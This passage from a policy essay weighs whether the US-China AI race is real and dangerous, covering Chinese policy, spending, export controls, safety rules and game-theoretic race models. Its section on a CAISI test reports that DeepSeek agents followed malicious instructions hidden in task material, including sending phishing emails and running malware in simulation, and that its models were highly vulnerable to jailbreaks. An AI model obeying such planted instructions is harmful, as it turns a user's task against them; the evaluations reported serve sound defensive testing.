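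Some algorithms also give large gains only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a new design improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A developer short of chips might test that design, see little benefit and drop it. Even if it stole the design from a company with more chips, it would gain less than that company.

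More chips mostly help a country discover better methods, and a follower can skip some of that research by copying. Chip controls and protection against leaks therefore work best together, because a country that tightened chip controls but neglected leaks would keep funding research that its rival could use.

### What six months could be worth

At today's pace of AI progress, a six-month lead is a modest advantage. AISI treats the gap in hacking ability as advance notice of roughly when anyone will be able to download capabilities that only a few companies now control. Hospitals and banks can use those months to fix their software. An American company can also charge more for the best model until a cheaper one matches it.

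The advantage would be much greater if AI sped up research for the leader alone. If American research became ten times as fast and Chinese research did not, America would make five years' worth of progress, at the current pace, in six months. To turn that into a decisive advantage, America would still have to design, test and mass-produce weapons, which takes factories as well as ideas, before China copied the AI or attacked it.

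In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a respectable case that countries have pulled ahead much less by inventing general-purpose technologies than by spreading them through their whole economies. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but America, which trained far more ordinary engineers and put machines into more kinds of factory, became the larger industrial power. If AI follows that pattern, a six-month lead at the frontier is worth little to a country whose firms adopt it years late. But the technologies Ding studied could not improve themselves, so his cases are weak evidence against anyone who expects AI to do so.

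### Would rivals allow it?

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang. They think a government that saw a rival nearing superintelligence would sabotage the project, since it could not count on surviving the rival's success. It might first secretly corrupt a training run, then cut the power to a data centre, and finally bomb the data centre. They expect this threat to deter both sides from seeking dominance. They call the standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already exists. They therefore oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI, which they expect would provoke China, but they still want America to make its own chips and keep them from terrorists and hostile states.

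If their argument is right, America can safely benefit from a small lead but can never exploit a large one.

Critics doubt that the threat would work as well as nuclear deterrence. RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) points out that nuclear weapons deter attacks by promising retaliation, while this scheme relies on a government acting on uncertain intelligence to strike a country that has not attacked anyone. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford questions whether either side could see the other's progress clearly enough, or do lasting damage.

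Anthropic's figures strengthen the second doubt. A government can find and hit a giant data centre, but if training a frontier model takes only weeks on a site the size of Horinger, the developer can move to another one. Bombing also can't destroy an algorithm that hundreds of people know. Sabotage might still slow the research, because the experiments need so many chips, but it seems more likely to delay a rival than to stop it. A government that expected only a short delay would have less reason to risk a war.

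### How the forecasts change the policy

The value of the American lead depends heavily on when AI can do the work of the best researchers. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published forecasts in which all the contributors expect this to happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress a good deal. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In a debate published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20% and gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation.

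The shorter forecast rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Such evidence is hard to interpret. METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, says both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure what much of what they saw meant. A sensible government would plan for both dates, which require different measures.

| Policy begun now | When it takes effect | If AI replaces top researchers in 2027 | If full automation comes around 2040 |
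|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits on renting chips | Within months | Slows China when it matters most | China has time to make its own |
| Better security against theft and distillation | From a few months | One of the few ways to widen the lead | Useful, with constant updating |
| A power plant that needs a grid connection | 2031 or 2032 | Too late | Eight years or more of electricity |
| A chip factory | Around 2031 | Too late | Matters greatly |
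| Helping firms and schools to use AI | Over many years | Too late | May matter most |

The call to out-build China in energy therefore makes most sense to people who think the decisive moment in AI is many years away, yet its supporters often justify their urgency by saying that moment is close. If it comes in 2027, a new transmission line would not carry any power until years afterwards. Someone who expects that date should care about the chips and power stations that already exist, who can steal from the companies that run them, and whether anyone can control the AI those companies build.

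If AI timelines are long, the infrastructure is valuable, but Zuckerberg's warning about a single month's delay is weak, because rival companies would have time to overtake one another many times before 2040.

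## Whether China is racing

China plainly wants to be a leading technological power. It is much less clear that China is trying to build AI that exceeds human ability, and nobody has tested whether it would slow down if America did.

Advocates of acceleration use all of these claims, but to support different arguments. Those who want American AI to outsell Chinese AI, or American forces to stay ahead, need only show that China is a serious competitor. The fear that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the rest is a reason to hurry only if China is trying to build it or could quickly start. An American slowdown would be pointless only if China carried on regardless.

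### What the government has asked for

In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China must occupy the "commanding heights" of core AI technology. In April 2025 he told it that China had to become self-reliant in AI and that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

The main policy since then is AI Plus, which the State Council published in August 2025. It sets targets for AI agents, smart devices and similar tools to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for China to become an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. The document covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation, but does not mention AGI.

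According to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), China's current five-year plan, which runs to 2030, is the first since chatbots became popular and America restricted chip exports, but official ambitions in high technology go back decades. In its proposals for the plan, the Party wanted China to take the lead in industrial applications of AI. It also called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in a list of technologies that starts with computer chips and does not include AI models.

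In April 2023 the Politburo said that China should attach importance to developing AGI and to preventing its risks. But the Chinese term can equally mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task, so the statement is weak evidence of a plan to build AI that surpasses humans.

The government has also tried to restrain some of the enthusiasm. Days after AI Plus came out, an official from the state planning agency promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition", according to Fortune (2025). Xi had warned local governments a month earlier against investing too much in AI. Both were worried about wasting money on the kind of overcapacity that has driven down electric car prices, which has little to do with safety.

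*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) used a trained program to compare pairs of Chinese policy directives and classify whether one broadened or narrowed the other. In AI policy up to 2024, it found 1,147 broadenings and 86 narrowings under Xi, compared with 36 and 10 under his predecessor, Hu Jintao. That fits a government keen to promote AI, but the counts are only a rough measure of policy direction, because a directive on hospital software counts as much as one on frontier models.

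Some Americans take China's focus on applications as a sign that it has settled for second place. An essay in the policy journal American Affairs suggests instead that Chinese leaders sincerely expect most of AI's benefits to come from using it widely. Even if they are right, China may fail to get those benefits. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, points to local governments that are short of cash and AI companies that struggle to make a profit.

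### What China spends

If China were sprinting towards superintelligence, its spending should be closer to America's.

| Who | Plan | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $650 billion on AI in 2026 | $650 billion |
| Bank of China | 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry over five years from 2025 | About $28 billion |
| Alibaba | 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years from 2025 | About $18 billion |

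The American figure comes from Brookings. Amadori and colleagues treat the trillion yuan as a government investment and a sign of growing official interest in AI. The sum is large, but it is financing from a state-owned bank, spread over several years and many kinds of company.

Nobody has a reliable total for China's AI spending, partly because so much public money passes through local funds and state banks. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies and governments would together invest $84–98 billion in AI that year. That is about a seventh of what the four American companies plan for 2026, although Chinese spending has probably risen since. The gap in compute is also wide, since Huawei's chip output this year is about 4% of Nvidia's.

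These figures are better evidence of what China can do now than of what it wants, because a company that cannot buy more good chips has little reason to build more data centres. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek trained the models that made it famous on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the American export limits then in force.

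Beijing's decision to hold back the first Nvidia H200 chips at customs is more revealing. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and thought the first country to build it would rule the rest, would probably have taken every chip it could get. The decision makes more sense if Beijing expects a long contest.

### Is the race an American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has traced how companies use the China argument, thinks the race to superintelligence began as a fiction. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", he writes in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote. He believes the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" and does not match how people in China talk about AI.

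Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They don't see the secrecy or the technology controls that went with the nuclear arms race, and they say that, at least in public, China isn't obviously talking or acting as if it wants to beat America to superintelligence. They compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

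In *A costly illusion of control* (2025), Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, expects an AI race between the West and China to produce many losers and no winners. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted America to race, wrote in 2024 of what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party mobilised for AGI.

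The main weakness of this evidence is that most of it is public, and a government would not describe a secret programme in a State Council document. Who first called AI development a race also matters less if the Chinese government now believes it is one.

### Chinese companies that aim at AGI

Several of China's leading developers say they are trying to build AGI or something beyond it, which is the best answer to Ó hÉigeartaigh. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI and that it might take two, five or ten years. The founders of Moonshot and Z.ai also describe AGI as their goal.

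In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further, calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. He described three stages on the way, the last of which is the recursive self-improvement that Americans worry about, where AI improves itself.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from October 2025, connects these ambitions to the state. The government builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards for testing models, and it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale. On this account, Beijing wants to combine AGI with wide use of AI rather than choose between them.

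This is plausible, and nothing in AI Plus rules it out. But an executive's speech is evidence of what the executive wants, or of what might please investors. It does not by itself show that the Party considers AGI necessary. Brookings treats Liang and Wu as exceptions and thinks most Chinese developers are competing on other things.

Some Chinese researchers also envision a different route to AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes an approach in which developers build an artificial "brain" and then let it learn by acting in the physical world through robots. A country seriously pursuing this route might appear to be merely automating its factories. For example, the city government of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring its machines into local car production, according to Harvard D3. This is probably ordinary industrial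 policy, but the experience could also help research of this kind.

Recent Chinese models have made it harder to claim that the country's developers don't care about the frontier. After the release of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in 2026, The Wire China published an article calling that claim a misconception, less than a year after it had published an argument that China wasn't racing.

The US government has no Manhattan Project for AGI either. American companies are pursuing AGI with their own money, and the government helps with permits, land and export policy. If that counts as racing, then by the same standard China is at least racing more slowly, because its government also helps companies that say they want AGI. At most, the evidence shows that some Chinese companies are racing, with far less compute, while their government mostly wants them to be useful.

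### How China answered the call to slow down

Chinese officials and state media treated Amodei's September essay mainly as an attempt to hold China back. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, as reported in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. (Stan reported that the commerce ministry had condemned it too. But the ministry's statement seems to date from a few days before the essay, when it was answering American accusations about distillation.)

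Chinese commentators thought Amodei had a commercial motive. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that he wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies have strong reasons to make AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is, because this raises their valuations. Critics in America also accuse both Amodei and his opponents of commercial motives.

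Others doubted that the slowdown would happen. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, that "no company will actually slow down". Ma thinks American companies want everyone else to slow down while they keep going. American opponents of a slowdown expect the same of China. Each side cites its suspicion of the other as a reason to carry on, without having had to show that the suspicion is correct.

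Li Yuhua, in a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, called the proposal a "Hongmen banquet", after a feast in Chinese history at which the hosts planned to murder their guest. Li argued that if a joint slowdown depended on model tests, compute monitoring and outside evaluators, existing American standards could become the world's rules and limit China's chance to catch up. If China refused to join, America could accuse it of shirking its responsibility for safety. Li's objection is to letting Americans write the rules, which the two governments could address by writing them together.

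The most direct rejection of a slowdown came from Gao Wen, who runs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". He opposed restrictions that hinder development "simply because of one concern or another", and wanted regulators to concentrate on making systems trustworthy. His objection would apply even if China and the US slowed down on equal terms, though he advises the government and does not decide its policy.

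Other Chinese officials take the risks seriously. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. In June a foreign ministry spokeswoman described AI as a new challenge that humanity must face together (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). Even *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a state media attack on Washington, relies on the argument that no winner of a race could escape AI's dangers.

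Amodei's plan asked for China's cooperation while denying it chips, so a friendly answer was unlikely. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a think tank, told the Associated Press that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on those terms could look like. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. So the reactions are good evidence that Beijing would reject a slowdown designed to keep it behind, but not that it would reject one that applied equally to both sides.

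China has reasons both to keep going and to slow down. A country that is behind gains the most ground by continuing when the leader stops. But the Communist Party has spent decades working to keep everything in China under its control, and an AI that nobody could correct would threaten the Party as much as anyone.

### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. The ministry said most AI technology would remain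 freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft weakens one argument that there is no race, which is that China has not imposed the technology controls one would expect in a race. Amadori and colleagues mention a similar sign, reports that the authorities had warned Chinese AI leaders not to travel to America, in case someone there pressed them for secrets or detained them.

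But the draft treats open-source models more leniently, and a government that believed a few months' lead could decide who rules the world would not let anyone download its best models. The draft looks more like an attempt to keep valuable know-how and companies in China and to gain bargaining power, as China has done with rare earths. If the final version drops the leniency for open-source models, that interpretation will need to change.

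### How China regulates safety

China has more binding rules on AI than the American federal government. By early 2026 its internet regulator had recorded more than 1,177 registrations of generative AI services, nearly a quarter of them from state-linked organisations, according to Harvard D3. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk and sets out what companies should test before they register. A model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of the harmless ones.

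Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. The label must be visible or audible where the content might mislead people, and the file must also contain a hidden label.

Much of this system exists to control what people read. The first category in the 2024 standard is content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state. A model could pass by refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square and still help someone plan a cyberattack. The rules apply only to services for the Chinese public, so a developer can train a dangerous model and use it internally without registering it. Still, China already has officials who can block a release, and it could extend their powers to frontier risks faster than America could create such a system.

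Officials appear to be thinking about those risks. In September 2025 a government-backed standards committee published a new version of its voluntary AI safety framework, which covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. Beijing issued another update a year later, at about the time it rejected the American slowdown, according to The News International.

Company promises are also voluntary. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about the results. A year later the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter regulation, graded developers on safety. Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba a D minus. Among American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C plus, but Meta and xAI got a D, so careful and careless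 companies do not divide by country.

China also releases models with open weights, and Global Times puts their downloads at more than 10 billion. This openness gives away part of any lead China has, which is reassuring to people who fear Chinese supremacy. It also alarms people who fear cheap biological weapons, because nobody can recall the models once they are released.

### What the test of DeepSeek found

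The best-known evidence of weak Chinese safeguards comes from CAISI, the American government's testing centre. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

In one test, its staff gave models overtly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, wording that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In another test, staff hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read for a task. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow them, and some sent phishing emails or ran malware in the simulation.

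CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. That is a reason to treat the results with caution, but R1-0528 has open weights, so anyone can repeat the test. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, so its test didn't cover any extra filters in DeepSeek's own app, but a criminal who downloaded the model would not have to use those filters.

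American models had more mixed results in an earlier test. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated jailbreak to test models on 50 harmful requests. The original R1 failed to block any of them. OpenAI's o1-preview let through 26%, but its GPT-4o let through 86% and Meta's open Llama 3.1 96%. Some American models evidently had weak safeguards too, and the best American developers improved theirs a lot within months.

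R1-0528 dates from May 2025, so the 94% figure is weak evidence about the Chinese models of late 2026. Weak safeguards also don't show that China is racing. DeepSeek may have skimped on safety to save time, but it may also have lacked money and staff, or thought the risk was small. The result is more useful as a warning about misuse.

### What would count as evidence

Another speech about AI leadership from either capital would add little. The table lists developments that would say more.

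| What to watch | Would suggest a race to superintelligence | Would suggest restraint | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips | The state gives most of them to one or two laboratories | They stay spread among many companies and uses | Mostly spread out, as far as outsiders can see |
| Foreign chips | China buys all it can | China turns some away to help its own chip makers | Officials held back H200s in January |
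| Openness | The best laboratories stop publishing models and methods | They keep publishing | Still fairly open, with export controls in draft |
| Official targets | A date for AGI or for automating AI research | Targets for use in industry and services | Targets for use |
| Safety rules | Exemptions for frontier developers | Rules that cover unreleased models and can stop a training run | Rules cover public services |
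| An American slowdown | Chinese training runs continue at full speed or grow | Chinese developers delay new models too | Untested |

Several of these signs are ambiguous. A company may stop publishing its models to make more money, and China could be turning away foreign chips to prepare for a longer race. Chinese developers might delay a model because they ran short of chips, which an observer could mistake for goodwill. The clearest sign of restraint would be China giving up progress it could have made, for example if Beijing stopped a training run that it had enough chips to finish.

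A sudden sprint would be hard to see from outside. A site the size of Horinger could train a frontier model in about five weeks, and nobody looking at the cooling towers could tell training from serving customers. Analysts would be more likely to notice the months of experiments beforehand, because researchers would need chips that Chinese companies are already using elsewhere, and those companies' customers would complain.

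## What models and experiments say about racing and safety

Opponents of an AI race often argue that developers in a hurry cut corners on safety. Researchers have built mathematical models of this claim, which show what has to be true for it to hold. The models cannot be used to estimate how likely a disaster is, because researchers choose the numbers that go into them, but they show how a race between sensible competitors could end badly and when it need not.

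### *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI:

1. There are *n* teams. Each has an ability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. Safety therefore costs speed.
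4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels make no difference.

A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for hostility. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

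*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, which rises with the number of teams and with their hostility. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The result depends on what teams know. If each team knows only its own ability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1). If everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. The table shows the chance of disaster under these formulas when *µ* is 2, meaning that the most able team could be ahead of the least able by twice as much as any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

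| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

As expected, hostility and extra rivals make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, teams that know where they stand have reasons to take risks that uninformed teams don't. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is just behind has to take them too.

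In some cases, though, extra teams can make the race slightly safer. This can happen when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With *µ* at 4 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

The teams would usually do better if they could all agree to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) calculates each team's expected payoff as the chance of a safe outcome times [1/*n* + (1 − *e*)(*n* − 1)/*n*], where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is their hostility to one another, with 1 meaning fully hostile. For five fully hostile teams that know nothing about ability, the expected payoff is 0.08 each. If all five took full precautions, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, and its expected payoff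 would be 0.2.

### When a race need not be more dangerous

The danger depends heavily on how much speed a team gives up for each unit of safety. If it gives up only *k* units of speed instead of one, the first formula becomes *s* = *µ* / (*ken*). For the five hostile teams in the table, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%, and at *k* = 0.4 they all take full precautions. If safety research made AI perform better, even a team that cared only about winning would do it.

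Some safety work also makes a model easier to sell, such as making it follow instructions more reliably. Other safety work, such as months of testing for hidden goals, mostly delays a release, so companies in a race are likely to neglect it first.

A large lead also helps. When all teams know each other's abilities, a leader ahead by at least *e* takes full precautions, because the second team can't profitably catch up by taking risks. This supports Amodei's case for widening the lead over China. But an American company has little room to slow down if another American company is just behind it, however far behind China is.

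Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each company can change its speed at any time, up to a maximum of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, which is below 1. Whenever the more capable AI is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate *α* as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's does.

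| Risk of disaster from racing | What the companies do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | They race |
| Between the two thresholds | They race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | They can keep pace with safety, and all-out racing is no longer stable |

The lower threshold equals the extra annual profit growth that the companies get by racing together. If racing made their profits grow 20 percentage points faster each year, they would race unless the annual risk of disaster exceeded roughly 20%. They accept this much risk because they consider their own lost profits but not the harm to everyone else.

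Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, which makes restraint easier. It can also make a leader more willing to wait. If safety knowledge is close behind, a leading company may pause and let its rival catch up so that both can continue at a safe speed. If it is far behind, the leader would give up too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

Fudenberg and Koh nearly reverse the older result on secrecy. In their model, restraint is harder when companies can hide their best models for a while, because a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they can't respond to each other. The newer model is the better guide to whether openness would help, because real governments and companies can watch each other and react. Still, a leader who learns that a rival is close behind could hurry out of fear.

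In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the market. Splitting the same resources among more companies makes the race faster and riskier. In a large enough market, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

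### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Countries can face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the argument "if we don't build it, they will" usually assumes this kind of game.

A stag hunt gives more reason for hope. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each can catch only a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and to chase hares if the other won't. Neither gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, so the obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs describe a stag hunt.

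The game that countries are in depends on how they weigh the prize of being first against the danger of hurrying. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between normal development and a faster kind with less attention to risk. When the advantage of being first outweighs the dangers of hurrying, both tend to hurry. When the dangers are greater, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country is certain to develop AGI first, so it cannot represent the lasting halt that MIRI wants. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) concludes that dangers that build up over time and threaten everyone could create conditions for cooperation.

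*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a disaster would have to be for two self-interested countries to pause. In its model, a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster is worth −*C*. If the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, a figure based on expert surveys. A country that pauses can still win later, without risking a disaster. The table applies the paper's formulas to two countries that are level, and to a leader so far ahead that it would win 99% of the time if both raced or both paused.

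| Cost of disaster (*C*) | Countries level | One country far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 2 | Both race or both pause (a stag hunt) | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause (a stag hunt) | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

The second row is awkward for people who want a long lead before they negotiate. Evenly matched countries could agree to pause, but a country far behind would refuse, because it would almost certainly lose a careful race and has little to lose by taking risks. The model leaves out bargaining, though, and a leader could offer the follower something in return for pausing, such as chips.

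The results also depend on how bad it is to come second. If a safe loss were worth 0.7 instead of 0, evenly matched countries could sustain a joint pause at any value of *C* in the table.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly believe that losing control of AI would be harmful. They cite opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI and that year's international safety summit in Britain. Most of this evidence predates Trump's return to office.

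### *The Manhattan Trap*

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to show that the assumptions behind the case for racing are reasons not to race. They argue that the case must assume both that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and draw three conclusions.

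Katzke and Futerman first argue that a race could start a war. Like Hendrycks and his co-authors, they think China would have reason to attack the American project before it was finished. China might not attack if it didn't understand the danger, but then it wouldn't be racing. America could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres would be hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, which would mean the race was very close and left no time for safety. America also gains little by racing if China can steal the research, and preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

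The second conclusion is that people would be more likely to lose control of the system. It would probably have to improve very fast to give anyone a decisive advantage, because otherwise rivals would copy it or intervene first. Fast improvement leaves little time to develop new methods of control. Losing control would also be terrible, because the system could overpower every army.

The third is that winning the race could destroy American democracy. The few people who controlled an obedient superintelligence would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans as they would have over China, which would make a coup much easier. The public would have little chance to prevent this if the project were rushed and secret.

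Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *q* expects 10*q* from cooperating and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so it should cooperate if *q* is more than 1/9. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs, *q* has to be more than 1/3. Both thresholds come from assumed payoffs, not measurements, but they show why an agreement might not need perfect verification.

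The argument is good against anyone who holds both assumptions, and the part about war is especially good because it doesn't require AI to escape anyone's control. The argument is much weaker against people who want American companies to sell more AI or the armed forces to use it better. Katzke and Futerman don't object to a general technological lead, and they think arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to work. Their argument also depends on both governments seeing the dangers. A president who thinks loss of control is a hoax and that China would never dare attack may see a prisoner's dilemma rather than the stag hunt Katzke and Futerman describe.

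They also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose America thinks that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. If America considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as extinction, it builds. But if it considered Chinese dominance only half as bad as extinction, and ignored the risk that China would lose control, building and holding back would be equally dangerous.

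### How much the judgement of China matters

A simple calculation separates some of these disagreements. Let *p* be the chance that America is first, *r* the chance of disaster whoever is first, and *v* the worth of a safe outcome led by China, where one led by America is worth 1 and a disaster 0. The expected value is

(1 − *r*)(*p* + (1 − *p*)*v*)

The numbers in the table are only an illustration.

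| What America does | *p* | *r* | Value if *v* = 0.3 | Value if *v* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.688 | 0.752 |
| Slows down alone | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.585 | 0.765 |
| Slows down under an agreement that both countries keep | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.774 | 0.846 |

Two people who agree on every risk here could still disagree about policy. Someone who thinks a Chinese-led world would be very bad should prefer racing to slowing down alone, while someone who thinks it would be tolerable should narrowly prefer slowing down. The preference switches when *v* is about 0.66. In either case, an agreement that both sides keep is better than racing because it reduces the risk without giving up the lead.

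The size of the lead also matters. If America could slow down alone and still have a 70% chance of being first, slowing down would be worth 0.711 even to the person who puts *v* at 0.3, more than racing. That is roughly Amodei's position. If a broken agreement left America no worse off than slowing down alone, that person should prefer an agreement to racing as long as it had at least a 55% chance of lasting.

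The formula uses the same *r* whoever wins, but if America slowed down and China kept racing, a Chinese win might still carry a 20% risk. For someone who puts *v* at 0.7, slowing down alone would then be worth 0.73, and racing would again be the better choice. The formula also leaves out war, smaller disasters and the harm from delaying AI's benefits. It counts every safe American win as equally good, even one that ends in a coup, and it assumes China will behave the same way whatever America does.

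### How people behave in a small race

Players in models choose by calculation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how real people choose. The study recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies in a technology race. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

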